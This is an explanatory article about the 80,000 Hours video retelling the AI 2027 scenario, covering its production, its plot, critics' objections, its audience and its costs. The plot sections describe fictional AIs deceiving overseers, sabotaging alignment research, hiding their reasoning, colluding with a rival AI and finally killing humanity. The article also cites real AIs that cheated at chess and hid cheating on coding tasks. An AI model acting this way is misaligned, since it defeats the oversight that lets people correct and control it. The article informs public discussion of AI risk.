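# "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence": the AI in Context video about AI 2027

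## What is the video, and who made it?

"We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" is a 34-minute YouTube video about how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years, and what could follow. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released it on 9 July 2025 to launch a new channel, AI in Context. The presenter is Aric Floyd, a former film and television actor. He spends most of the video retelling *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company builds ever stronger AI systems. The story has two alternative endings, one in which humanity dies out and another in which a small committee ends up with vast power. Floyd also includes short explanations, an interview with the scenario's lead author, comments from experts who doubt parts of it, and a closing appeal to viewers.

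In the video, artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. Floyd contrasts it with "tool AI", narrow products that help a person do a job the way a calculator or Google Maps does. An AGI would do the job itself, and a company could give it instructions in ordinary language. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, uses a slightly stricter definition on the 80,000 Hours podcast. His "true superintelligence" would also learn on the job from as little data as a human needs, or less.

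An AI is aligned if it is really trying to do what people ask of it. Good behaviour is weak evidence of this, because a misaligned system may behave well in a test only to pass it. A misaligned AI need not be hostile. Training may have given it the wrong goal, much as pressure to maximise profit might lead a company to pollute. The video uses "adversarially misaligned" only for a system that knows its goals differ from ours and deceives us because of it. None of this assumes that the AI is conscious. In the soundtrack, which 80,000 Hours later replayed on its podcast, Floyd compares such an AI to the Volkswagen Group, which he does not think is alive but does think wants less regulation.

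### The scenario behind it

Kokotajlo and four colleagues published AI 2027 online on 3 April 2025. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and the group wanted to work out what that would look like. They found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague", so they included dates and quantities in theirs, accepting that this meant depicting one possible future out of many. AI 2027 opens with their prediction that superhuman AI will change the world more within ten years than the Industrial Revolution did.

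Kokotajlo had tried something like this before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". In it he anticipated training runs costing $100 million, sweeping US controls on AI chip exports, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, describes what followed in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the 2021 post. While he worked there, he could not speculate freely in public and did not publish the sequel he had promised about 2027 and beyond. He broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. 80,000 Hours recounts that he risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left.

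The 2021 post is a large part of the case for taking the scenario seriously. Floyd leads with it, introducing Kokotajlo as someone known for being "very early and very right". Kokotajlo and colleagues are more modest, writing that the post "got many things wrong" but was surprisingly successful overall.

AI 2027 has four other authors. Eli Lifland was then first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting competition. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. Alexander, already a well-known blogger, volunteered to rewrite the group's material in an engaging style, and his co-authors credit him with the fun parts. The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit funded mainly by the Survival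 and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. The authors then threw the draft away and wrote it again. They say they weren't aiming at any particular conclusion and asked at each step what seemed the most plausible continuation. This produced the race ending, in which humanity dies out. Only afterwards did they write a second branch, from roughly the same premises, because they also wanted to show "a more hopeful way things could end". The first ending is therefore where their best guesses led, while the second began from a wish to find a way out. One author tells Floyd on camera that they did "one and a half" futures. The writing also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame, and comments from more than a hundred people.

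Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the scenario is not a "recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for predictive accuracy. In November 2025 they added a note about the year in the title. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median estimates, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of existing, were somewhat later. The title therefore does not mean that they expected AGI by 2027.

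*AI 2027* was an honest attempt at an accurate forecast, but it was also meant to alarm people, and the two aims are compatible. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that part of the point was "to sort of wake up the world" to what the AI companies say they are building. The authors kept their advice for other publications. The largest of these is a 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce as a proposal and not a prediction. It calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which also notes that Vice President JD Vance had read the original scenario.

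### A careers charity turns to AI, and then to YouTube

80,000 Hours developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. It publishes articles and a podcast, runs a job board, and advises people one to one. It has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also worked on subjects such as pandemics, global health and animal welfare.

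That changed in early 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that its new work would go towards helping people "work on safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI". It thought AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have guessed five years before, and it saw a chance to influence the outcome before laws and norms settled. The shift meant doing little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. 80,000 Hours called the decision a bet that might not succeed.

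The announcement originally used the phrase "AGI by 2030". Early in 2026 the organisation changed this to "within the next decade", and it now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. The video therefore came out before its makers adopted less urgent public language about timelines.

80,000 Hours had already released two explainer videos of about ten minutes each, one on AI and one on catastrophic pandemics. Phoebe Brooks, a writer and director, wrote the scripts from the website's articles and hired the crews. For the AI video, her team filmed a tiny city of circuit boards through macro lenses to make it look huge. 80,000 Hours turned to video because many people who would value its research found long articles hard going, and because video cost far less to promote to a new audience. Promoting a video cost about a hundredth as much per extra hour of attention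 as promoting an article, or about a tenth as much with production costs included.

In mid-2024, 80,000 Hours decided to start a proper video programme. It hired Chana Messinger to run the programme from February 2025, and Floyd joined soon after. They planned to make videos centred on a strong personality that would lead people to change careers, raise the status of ideas about AI risk and motivate people to act.

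Messinger taught high-school maths and then worked on community health at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Floyd, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*, acted in Los Angeles while on "perpetual leave" from a physics degree at Stanford. The staff page *Aric Floyd* shows that he also worked in operations at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and helped it explain its work to outsiders. Before that he taught on a fellowship for teenagers interested in global problems. He is also one of the channel's main scriptwriters.

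### Why they began with a story

When the team launched the channel, it listed four things it wanted the first video to convey: that superintelligence is plausible, that it might come soon, that it might determine much of what happens in the coming years and decades, and that things are not on track to go well. The video used the AI 2027 scenario to convey these points, but none of them depends on the scenario's particular events, so viewers could reject the plot and still accept all four.

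The makers argued that a story like AI 2027 suited a new channel, which its audience had no reason to trust yet. A video called something like "Why AI might pose an existential risk" would require strangers to trust the people making the case, whereas a good story gives them a reason to keep watching before they have decided whether to trust anyone. One early reader had the opposite intuition, that specific predictions need more trust. The choice was also practical, since AI 2027 had already proved unusually good at reaching people outside the field.

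The team had in mind a thoughtful viewer who had followed AI lightly since ChatGPT and had not made up their mind. It wanted to offer that person a better framework than "it's all hype" or "build it as fast as possible". In *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, the newsletter post that announced the video, 80,000 Hours also recommended the video to anyone considering a career in reducing AI risk, and added that it was time for the broader public to enter the conversation. In the closing minutes, Floyd says he will be happy if people just talk to their friends and family, but he also says that there are "not nearly enough" people working on the problem and points to courses and jobs in the description. 80,000 Hours exists to fill such jobs, so the video was openly meant for recruitment as well as public education.

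The team at 80,000 Hours later felt that the story-first approach had left something out. They wrote in their introduction to their third video, in 2026, that with the first two they had been "circling around the central message". They wanted, at least once, to go through a whole argument for worrying that humans could lose control of AI, and they built the third video around a book that makes one.

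### Nine weeks of work

*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) gives the best account of the production. The video took about nine weeks to make, so counting back from the release date, work began in early May, roughly a month after the scenario came out. Choosing a topic took almost no time. The outline and script took three to four weeks, the shoot took three days, and editing took about four and a half weeks, from the end of shooting to launch.

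Scripting was the hard part. The team looks for stories to which it can attach technical points, and a script needs research, a strong opening and a sound structure. Writing for this video continued "until and through the last minute", so the team had to record extra voiceover and reshoot some material. Colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers commented on drafts, and the team seeks the advisers' sign-off as part of its launch routine. It's hard to say how much these reviewers changed, since Messinger describes the process but not individual corrections.

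The team shoots the main footage on cinema cameras in a rented studio, with a professional crew that includes a director of photography, a head lighting technician and a sound operator. It records interviews separately, often by video call. Editing goes through many rounds, and a single round can bring more than 200 comments, from "this cut feels fast" to proposals to reshoot a section.

Brooks managed, produced and edited the project. She was not yet a full-time member of the team. Before 80,000 Hours, she had directed award-winning shorts, music videos and commercials. Messinger thinks Brooks's work and Floyd's acting background explain the "cinematic" look, which commenters praised most. The team had expected to make something closer to the graphics-heavy explainers of Vox, the American news site, and Messinger calls the outcome "kind of a lucky accident".

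It still became the channel's usual style. The channel's second video was about an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The Webby Awards' *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* (2026) lists Brooks as its producer, director and editor, Messinger as producer and writer, and Floyd as writer and host. That video won a Webby, an award for internet work, but the AI 2027 video did not. By spring 2026 the team had four full-time members, according to 80,000 Hours' *Open contracting position* (2026), and described its output as "documentary-style".

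80,000 Hours and the AI Futures Project are separate organisations, but the video was not fully independent of the people whose work it presents. Kokotajlo gave an interview for it, and the AI 2027 website now has a "Watch" button that links to it. When 80,000 Hours played the video's soundtrack on its podcast, with Kokotajlo as the guest, the host Luisa Rodriguez introduced it as "kind of a rough summary" of his forecast.

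## How does the video tell the story and its two endings?

Floyd spends about two-thirds of the video telling the scenario's story. It runs from 3:53 to 26:30, according to the chapter times in the YouTube description, which Video Highlight's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* reproduces. He follows the scenario's order of events and keeps most of its dates and figures, but he cuts a great deal, and some of his cuts to the endings change what happens.

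### From mid-2025 to the vote

In the first 75 seconds, Floyd presents Kokotajlo's forecasting record and plays a clip of a politician who says he has read the scenario. He also reveals the ending, saying that the authors predict human extinction "unless we make different choices".

He then describes AI in the summer of 2025, when the team was filming. He counts only a few serious competitors in the race to AGI, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because competing is so expensive. Training a leading model takes about 10% of the world's supply of the most advanced chips, and since 2017 developers have mostly put more data and computing power into the same basic design, the transformer. Floyd uses blocks to show how much computing power went into GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, which took nearly 70 times as much by the scenario's figures. He says OpenBrain's Agent-0 took a hundred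 times as much as GPT-4 (50 times by the scenario's figures) and admits that he doesn't have enough blocks to show it.

The story starts with AI agents that can book a holiday or research a question online, but often fail. Floyd compares them to keen interns who are sometimes "shockingly incompetent". He says this prediction has already come true, because OpenAI and Anthropic released their first agents in May 2025. His claim is a little generous, since Kokotajlo and colleagues had already mentioned an earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, in April.

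OpenBrain designs its next model, Agent-1, mainly to speed up AI research, and the rest of the plot depends on this. With Agent-1's help, research goes 50% faster, so a better model arrives sooner and speeds up research further. Floyd pauses the story to explain why such feedback loops are hard to grasp. He gives the example of March 2020, when he knew Covid infections were doubling about every three days but was still shocked when hundreds became millions within weeks.

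In AI 2027, OpenBrain improves its algorithms at 1.5 times the normal speed with Agent-1, three times with Agent-2, four and later ten times with Agent-3, and 50 times with Agent-4. These multipliers cover only better methods, which the authors count as about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows no faster than before. The authors also expect diminishing returns, so a hundredfold speed-up would bring researchers to physical limits sooner but not past them. Floyd gives only the first multiplier and the weekly pace of Agent-4, and he leaves out the limits.

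Meanwhile, China begins to nationalise its AI research. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. The company keeps the model for internal use. In February 2027, Chinese agents steal Agent-2's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The US government adds military personnel to OpenBrain's security team and orders a retaliatory cyberattack, which does little damage. After 80,000 Hours played the video's audio on its podcast, Rodriguez suggested that some people would find this part "spy movie-y". Kokotajlo thought such a theft "quite plausible". Security staff at AI companies had told him that Chinese intelligence had probably already infiltrated those companies.

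In March 2027, OpenBrain finishes Agent-3, the first AI that is clearly better at coding than the best human engineers. The company runs 200,000 copies, which equal 50,000 of the best engineers working at 30 times human speed. Agent-3 also stops reasoning in English. Floyd explains in another aside that today's written chain-of-thought reasoning lets people check how a model reached its answer. A denser private language would be more efficient, but people couldn't read it. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that each token, the word or part of a word a model writes at one step, carries about 17 bits of information, and that feeding the model's internal state straight back into it could carry over 1,000 times as much.

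AI 2027 attaches a condition to this that Floyd omits. If the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Much of the plot depends on the guess that they won't. The safety team sees Agent-3 lie less and less, but because nobody can read its reasoning, the team cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

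Floyd expects viewers to find this far-fetched but calls it one of the best-grounded parts of the story. He points to real AI systems that hacked a computer to win at chess, or cheated on coding tasks and then learned to hide the cheating. Later he reviews how the misalignment developed. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, though it flatters people. He likens it to Leslie Knope, the earnest local official in the sitcom *Parks and Recreation*. Agent-3 has the wrong goals but doesn't think of humans as enemies, and Agent-4 is the first to be adversarially misaligned. This closely matches the scenario's account.

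Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at 50 times human speed, so a year's progress takes a week. Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of this but not proof, and someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company executives and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

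Floyd doesn't explain what the evidence was. In the scenario, Agent-3 finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment research when random noise is added to them, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Tools for reading Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover surprisingly often. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the tools have raised false alarms before.

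At this point Floyd asks viewers to pause the video and think about how they would vote. They could keep using Agent-4, perhaps earning trillions of dollars and preserving America's lead over China, or slow down and risk losing that lead. It's a good way to make people feel the pressure on the committee, but viewers have a much easier decision because Floyd tells the story from what he calls a "God's eye view". He has already said that Agent-4 is misaligned, while the committee knows only that it might be. Floyd also gives viewers just two options, freezing Agent-4 or going "full steam ahead", but the committee in the scenario has a third. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes to continue at almost full speed with extra safety training and closer monitoring.

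### The race ending

Floyd tells the race ending first and introduces it as the authors' best guess. The committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 becomes more careful and designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4 and Agent-5.

Agent-5 is far better than the best humans in nearly every field, including office politics. It wins more autonomy from the committee with prototypes of profitable products, cures for diseases and ways to beat China. It soon works throughout the government and the military, and losing it would feel to its users like losing their laptop, best friend and closest mentor at once.

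By 2028, Agent-5 is secretly talking to its Chinese rival, which is also misaligned. Both AIs benefit from an arms race, because frightened governments hand them more power. They push the tension to its peak and then produce a peace treaty, under which the two countries let them design a joint successor, Consensus-1. People celebrate when Consensus-1 takes over, and from then on no human has any control.

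Floyd says there is "no sudden apocalypse". Consensus-1 builds factories, gathers resources and reshapes the world to suit its alien values, and humanity eventually dies out because people are in the way. He compares this to humans killing chimpanzees to build Kinshasa. He says "the brutal indifference of it" affects him most.

In the scenario, Consensus-1 eventually kills humanity, but at first it looks like a success, bringing cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a luxurious basic income for everyone. As its factories spread, people become too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, which silently infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

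The motive is the same in both versions, so Floyd is fair to describe the AI as indifferent. But he also says that Consensus-1 "doesn't go out of its way to wipe out humanity", which is hard to reconcile with the biological weapons. His version is less lurid and probably easier for a newcomer to accept. It also gives viewers fewer claims to dispute, because it includes no method or date.

Floyd also leaves out how the United States turns down a Chinese offer to negotiate a pause. In the scenario, the Chinese leader is frightened by his own experts' case that AI is misaligned, and in November 2027 he offers the United States "unprecedented concessions" in return for a pause. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, and he agrees with them. In Floyd's telling, competition drives both countries forward.

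### The slowdown ending

The slowdown ending runs for less than two and a half minutes, compared with four for the race ending. It is brisker and more hopeful in tone, but viewers hear at the start that it shows humanity "muddling through and getting lucky", and only somewhat lucky, because the result is a kind of oligarchy.

This time the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain isolates the copies of Agent-4 from one another and brings in dozens of outside researchers. They find that Agent-4 has been sabotaging research and covering it up, so OpenBrain shuts it down and restarts older models, giving up much of its lead. It then builds Safer-1, which reasons only in English so that people can follow its thinking. Safer-2 and Safer-3 are more powerful, and Floyd says that they too remain under control.

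The President meanwhile uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to merge the other American AI projects into OpenBrain. The company now has half of the world's computing power for AI and slowly rebuilds its lead. By 2028 it has Safer-4, an aligned AI much smarter than any human. With its help, the United States negotiates a treaty with China, and the two sides design a new AI only to enforce the peace. Robots, fusion power and cures for many diseases follow, and a universal basic income ends poverty. Ten people on the committee still control Safer-4. The ending closes as rockets leave to settle the solar system.

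Floyd makes alignment sound easier than it is in the scenario. There, Safer-1 is still misaligned. It is safer only because people can read its thoughts and would notice it plotting, and this slows OpenBrain down. Safer-1 accelerates research 20-fold, while Agent-4 could accelerate it 70-fold. The researchers train and examine many more misaligned models before they find a method that works for Safer-2. When Safer-4 arrives, they disagree about whether it is really aligned, because AIs wrote most of the tests. Some ask for more time, but OpenBrain presses on because its Chinese rival is close behind. AI 2027 does have the gamble succeed, so Floyd gets the outcome right, but he leaves out how risky it was.

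Floyd changes the treaty more. He assures viewers that this time the talks between the AIs are not "a secret plot to overthrow humanity", and that the US government knows about them throughout. Both statements are true of the scenario, but the talks do include a secret deal against the Chinese government. In AI 2027, the Chinese AI approaches Safer-4 in secret and offers to betray its own government. The two AIs divide up the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4. They then write a decoy treaty for the public and use its enforcement system to uphold their real bargain. Safer-4 reports everything to the White House, while Chinese leaders hear only the decoy version.

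Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. The protests lead to a bloodless, drone-assisted coup, followed by elections. The American and Chinese AIs had planned this for years. Similar events follow in other countries, which join a world government that is called the United Nations but is under "obvious US control".

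None of this appears in the video, though Floyd does keep the small committee with enormous power and later describes it as one of the scariest things in the scenario. A viewer could therefore think that the United States and China had settled their differences as equals. In the scenario, the hopeful ending is also an American victory, and some viewers would find that much less hopeful.

### Smaller changes and missing uncertainty

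Several other details differ as well. Most look like simplifications or slips, and few affect the plot.

| Detail | Video | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Full version of Agent-1 | OpenBrain never releases it | OpenBrain releases it in early 2026 |
| Price of Agent-3-mini, the public version of Agent-3 | A tenth of an OpenBrain employee's salary | A tenth of the price of Agent-3 |
| Treaty in the race ending | 2028 | 2029 |
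| Committee in the slowdown ending | Ten members | Ten to twenty members after the companies merge |
| Treaty AI in the slowdown ending | Works alongside each country's existing AI | Replaces the old AIs and the chips they run on |

Floyd describes Agent-3's enormous workforce but not how much it speeds up research, which is the most misleading omission among the numbers. In theory, 50,000 engineers at 30 times human speed do the work of 1.5 million. In the scenario, they make OpenBrain's research only four times faster at first, because coding is just one part of research and the other parts limit its pace. A viewer who hears only the size of the workforce will probably imagine a much larger speedup.

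The video also leaves out most of AI 2027's statements of uncertainty. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because it largely extends existing trends. During 2027, the AIs in the scenario go from doing most of an engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues call that pace roughly their median guess and think it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. They compare forecasting beyond that point to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. Floyd gives none of these ranges while telling the story. The video's description links to the full scenario, to an update of the scenario's timelines model and to a post in which Kokotajlo moved his own median to 2028.

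### The critics and the closing appeal

When the story ends, Floyd says it is "very unlikely" that things will happen exactly as AI 2027 describes. But he thinks the underlying forces are already visible, especially the conflict between wanting to be careful and wanting to get ahead. He doesn't want to accept the scenario uncritically, so he plays short clips from people who disagree with parts of it.

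One critic finds the slowdown ending especially implausible because alignment comes so easily. People slow down a little, ask the AI to solve the problem, and it works, "like a fantasy story". Another says that the public would accept neither ending, so both would require a complete collapse of democratic influence. The speaker in the most sceptical clip has heard for 12 to 15 years that AGI is imminent, and expects it to take at least another decade and probably much more. Other clips contain narrower objections, such as that no existing trend shows when full automation will arrive, and that the step from automated engineers to radically superhuman AI might take longer than AI 2027 predicts. One forecast is for around 2031.

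Floyd doesn't name these speakers aloud. The video's description thanks Ryan Greenblatt, Nate Soares, Max Harms, Katja Grace, Mark Beall and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who all work on AI risk or policy, as well as Kokotajlo and his co-author Lifland. It doesn't match them to clips, so it doesn't show who raised which objection.

Floyd then says that none of the experts doubts a "wild future" is coming, and that they differ only on whether today's kindergartners will finish college first. His summary fits the clips about timing but not the first two, which are about whether alignment would be so easy and whether the public would put up with any of it. Floyd supports his point by quoting Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who calls it a sign of "total unseriousness" to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since even many sceptical experts think we may build it within a decade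 or two.

Floyd has three takeaways. The first is that AGI could arrive soon, because no grand discovery or "big deep mystery" seems to stand in the way. He states this more confidently than the clips he has just played justify. The second is that by default we won't be ready, because companies have incentives to build machines they can't understand or turn off. The third is that AGI is about jobs, geopolitics and power as well as technology. He especially worries that ordinary people will lose their influence. They can still demand information from AI companies, but he thinks they won't be able to for much longer.

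The policy advice comes from an interviewee, who says companies shouldn't be allowed to build superintelligence until they know how to make it safe and democratically accountable. He admits that a law in one state or country wouldn't be enough, because the race would continue elsewhere. For now, he mainly advocates transparency.

Floyd had worried about AI for years with friends and colleagues, but reading the scenario made him want to call his family. He tells viewers that instead of being enthusiastic or dismissive, they can worry about AI a great deal "and maybe do something about it". He says the world needs better research, better policy and more accountability for AI companies, and he invites people to look out for a moment when their skills match what is needed. Finally, he asks them to comment on which part of the scenario they found least plausible, and to think of someone who should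 see the video, perhaps a sceptical friend, an uncle curious about ChatGPT or their member of Congress.

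## How many people watched it, and what is known of its effect?

Messinger and her colleagues expected the video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. It had about 178,000 by its third day and nearly two million after a week. 80,000 Hours counted more than three million in the first month and 5.1 million by September 2025. Messinger gives 8.9 million for late December 2025, in a table that misprints the year as 2024. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that the video had recently passed ten million, which is the makers' latest count.

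Most of the views therefore came well after the launch. By December the video was gaining views much more slowly, but on most days it still got more than the channel's next video, which was almost three months newer.

By then the video had about 35,000 comments and 363,000 likes, more than thirty likes for every dislike. It had also brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers, or one for every 45 views. Messinger compares these figures with typical YouTube rates, and by that standard the likes are healthy, the subscriptions strong and the comments slightly low. But she got the typical rates from the chatbot Claude, so the comparison isn't very reliable.

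The scenario had already reached a large audience without the video. According to 80,000 Hours, about a million people visited its web page in the first few weeks. Adding that figure to the video's view count would overstate the total audience, because one person can account for several views and the two audiences overlap, especially since the site and the video link to each other.

### Ten minutes a view

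The average view covered 29% of the video, or just under ten minutes. Across 8.9 million views of the 34-minute video, that comes to about 1.46 million hours of viewing, close to the 1.4 million Messinger reports. Either figure is more than twice the roughly 579,000 hours people spent on all of 80,000 Hours' articles, podcasts and videos in 2024.

The two endings come well after the ten-minute mark. Floyd reaches the committee's vote about 20 minutes in, so someone who watched for the average time would have heard the spoiler about extinction at the start but not how it happens.

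Messinger reports only the average, though, which doesn't show how many people got that far. If everyone had stopped after ten minutes, no views would have included both endings. The average would be the same if 29% of viewers had watched everything and the rest had left at once, but then about 2.6 million views would have included both. The true number is presumably somewhere in between.

She suspects that 29% isn't an especially good result. It is similar to the figures for the two earlier explainers from 80,000 Hours, 23% for the one on AI and 35% for the one on pandemics. But those videos were much shorter, so their viewers stayed for only two to four minutes.

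### What an hour cost

Messinger puts the total cost at about $160,000, or $0.11 per watch hour. About $50,000 of that was direct spending, and the rest was the value of about 450 hours of staff time. Floyd had earlier given Abramovitch and Chen a total of $126,000 for *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). He reported almost the same direct spending, $50,750, but valued the staff time at only about $75,200. Messinger says her total depends on assumptions about how to count that time. The choice makes little difference to the cost per watch hour, which is $0.09 with the lower total.

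The value of an hour of watching is much harder to estimate. Messinger thinks reasonable estimates run from a third to a three-hundredth of the value of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people 80,000 Hours is looking for, and they probably engage less deeply, but most of them would not have found the organisation otherwise. With this discount, the equivalent of an hour's reading costs between about $0.34 and $34.

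Messinger writes that even the worst case is towards the cheaper end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. She doesn't give the costs of the other programmes, but in 2024 the organisation spent $10.38 million and recorded those 579,000 hours of attention, which gives a rough comparison of about $18 an hour. The video's worst case is nearly twice as expensive per hour. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rest of 80,000 Hours, because its spending also pays for career advice and a job board, which aren't meant to produce hours of attention. Still, the video looks like good value over most of Messinger's range and poor value at the very bottom, and nobody knows where in the range it falls.

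### Comparing it with other videos

Abramovitch and Chen tried to put AI safety channels on a common scale. Both are involved with Manifund, an organisation that funds such videos, and they wanted better estimates of what the money achieves. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They divide the result by the cost in dollars. The three Q factors are:

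- **Qa, the audience.** A person picked at random from the world's population counts as 1. Someone with more influence or at a turning point in their career counts for more, and an audience consisting only of the US President might count as a billion.
- **Qf, fidelity.** This covers how important the message is and how well it gets through. The reference is an average minute from Robert Miles, a YouTuber known for explaining AI safety. If it takes two minutes of another video to match one of his, that video scores 0.5.
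- **Qm, agreement with one's own values.** It runs from 1, for the message one most wants people to hear, to −1 for its exact opposite.

All three factors depend on judgement, so Abramovitch and Chen invite readers to enter their own values. With Abramovitch's values, good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video would buy about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar, and paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about ten. The December figures for "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" give about 525 minutes per dollar before adjustment. AI in Context scored well even though it had spent over $100,000 on a single video, compared with $10,000 to $20,000 for others. Chen says one might have expected many cheap videos to be the best value.

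Several readers objected to counting every minute equally. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour-long video, although the longer one would produce more viewer minutes. Michael Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute matters far less to a viewer than the first. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a very short clip, and that the value of extra minutes falls only slightly.

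The disagreement makes little difference for this video. Dickens re-ranked ten channels by views per dollar, and AI in Context came second, behind a TikTok account. It came first when he combined views and viewer minutes using a geometric mean. Some of the data behind these rankings was poor. Michaël Trazzi, who runs the TikTok account, said the estimate of his viewer minutes was wrong by a factor of ten. Floyd had supplied the actual watch data for AI in Context, so its ranking is more reliable.

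Dickens also pointed out that one hit is weak evidence of how well a channel's next video will do. Messinger agreed and said she expected "a lot of regression to the mean".

A more basic problem is that viewer minutes don't measure what people do after watching. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who act on a video's appeal. His example is a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that was almost entirely about emailing politicians. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. Trazzi believes a video with 1.4 million views produced far fewer emails through the same tool, because the appeal wasn't its main subject.

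"We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" is closer to the second kind, with an appeal in its closing minutes and links in the description. Trazzi suggested asking the linked organisations whether their traffic rose after the first million views. He also said his own measure was limited, since a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

### Why it spread

Messinger's explanations for the video's popularity include its topic, storytelling, cinematic look, strong opening and emotional ending, as well as Floyd's charm. She calls the constant testing of titles and thumbnails "crucial". 80,000 Hours also announced the video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, and other YouTubers recommended it.

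In a later post about this testing, 80,000 Hours says it makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after launch. YouTube shows different versions to different people, and the team picks a winner after about six hours. At least two of the channel's first three winning thumbnails were made after launch. The team finds it hard to predict which thumbnails will do well, though big text and graphs tend to.

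The newsletter probably helped bring in early views but can't account for millions of them. Only 4% of the traffic, or about 350,000 views by December, came from outside YouTube. Even if YouTube failed to trace some shared links, most of the views must have come from its own recommendations. The share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube showed it to them also rose over time. Messinger takes this to mean that the strangers YouTube reached liked it more than the first viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter.

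The channel's second video, on MechaHitler, came out on 2 October 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*. It is a useful comparison because the same people made it in the same style and again tested thumbnails after launch.

| By late December 2025 | "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
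| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| Total cost | $160,000 | $174,000 |

The second video got less than a third as many views as the first. It had been out for less time, but Messinger says that views of both had clearly tailed off by then. People who saw the second video's thumbnail were more likely to click, and they watched a larger share of the video. Hank Green, a science YouTuber with a huge following, urged his audience to watch it twice, which had no noticeable effect on views.

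How well the videos were made can help explain why a new channel got millions of views twice, but it doesn't easily explain the gap in views between them, since the second held its audience at least as well as the first. Messinger guesses that the second video was less shareable, had a weaker emotional climax and lacked the novelty of a channel's debut. She also thinks AI 2027 "seems to do well by default".

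Other channels' versions of the scenario support her view. Drew Spartz released a 37-minute adaptation, "AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover", on his channel, Species, apparently a little before 80,000 Hours released its own. A listing of Species videos from about two months after its release shows it with 2.86 million views, more than four times as many as any other video on the channel. A 15-minute version by Mithuna Yoganathan, a physics YouTuber, did about eight times as well as her average video. BBC World Service's eight-minute *AI2027* (2025) recreated scenes with AI image and video tools and included criticism from the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Messinger says it was an outlier success for the BBC too.

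These versions differ greatly in length, look and presenter, so the scenario itself probably accounted for much of their appeal. But this evidence is biased, because people are more likely to mention adaptations that did well than ones that flopped. General interest in AI risk was also growing. According to Abramovitch, a newer Species video was already doing better than the 80,000 Hours one by October 2025.

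### Did it change anything?

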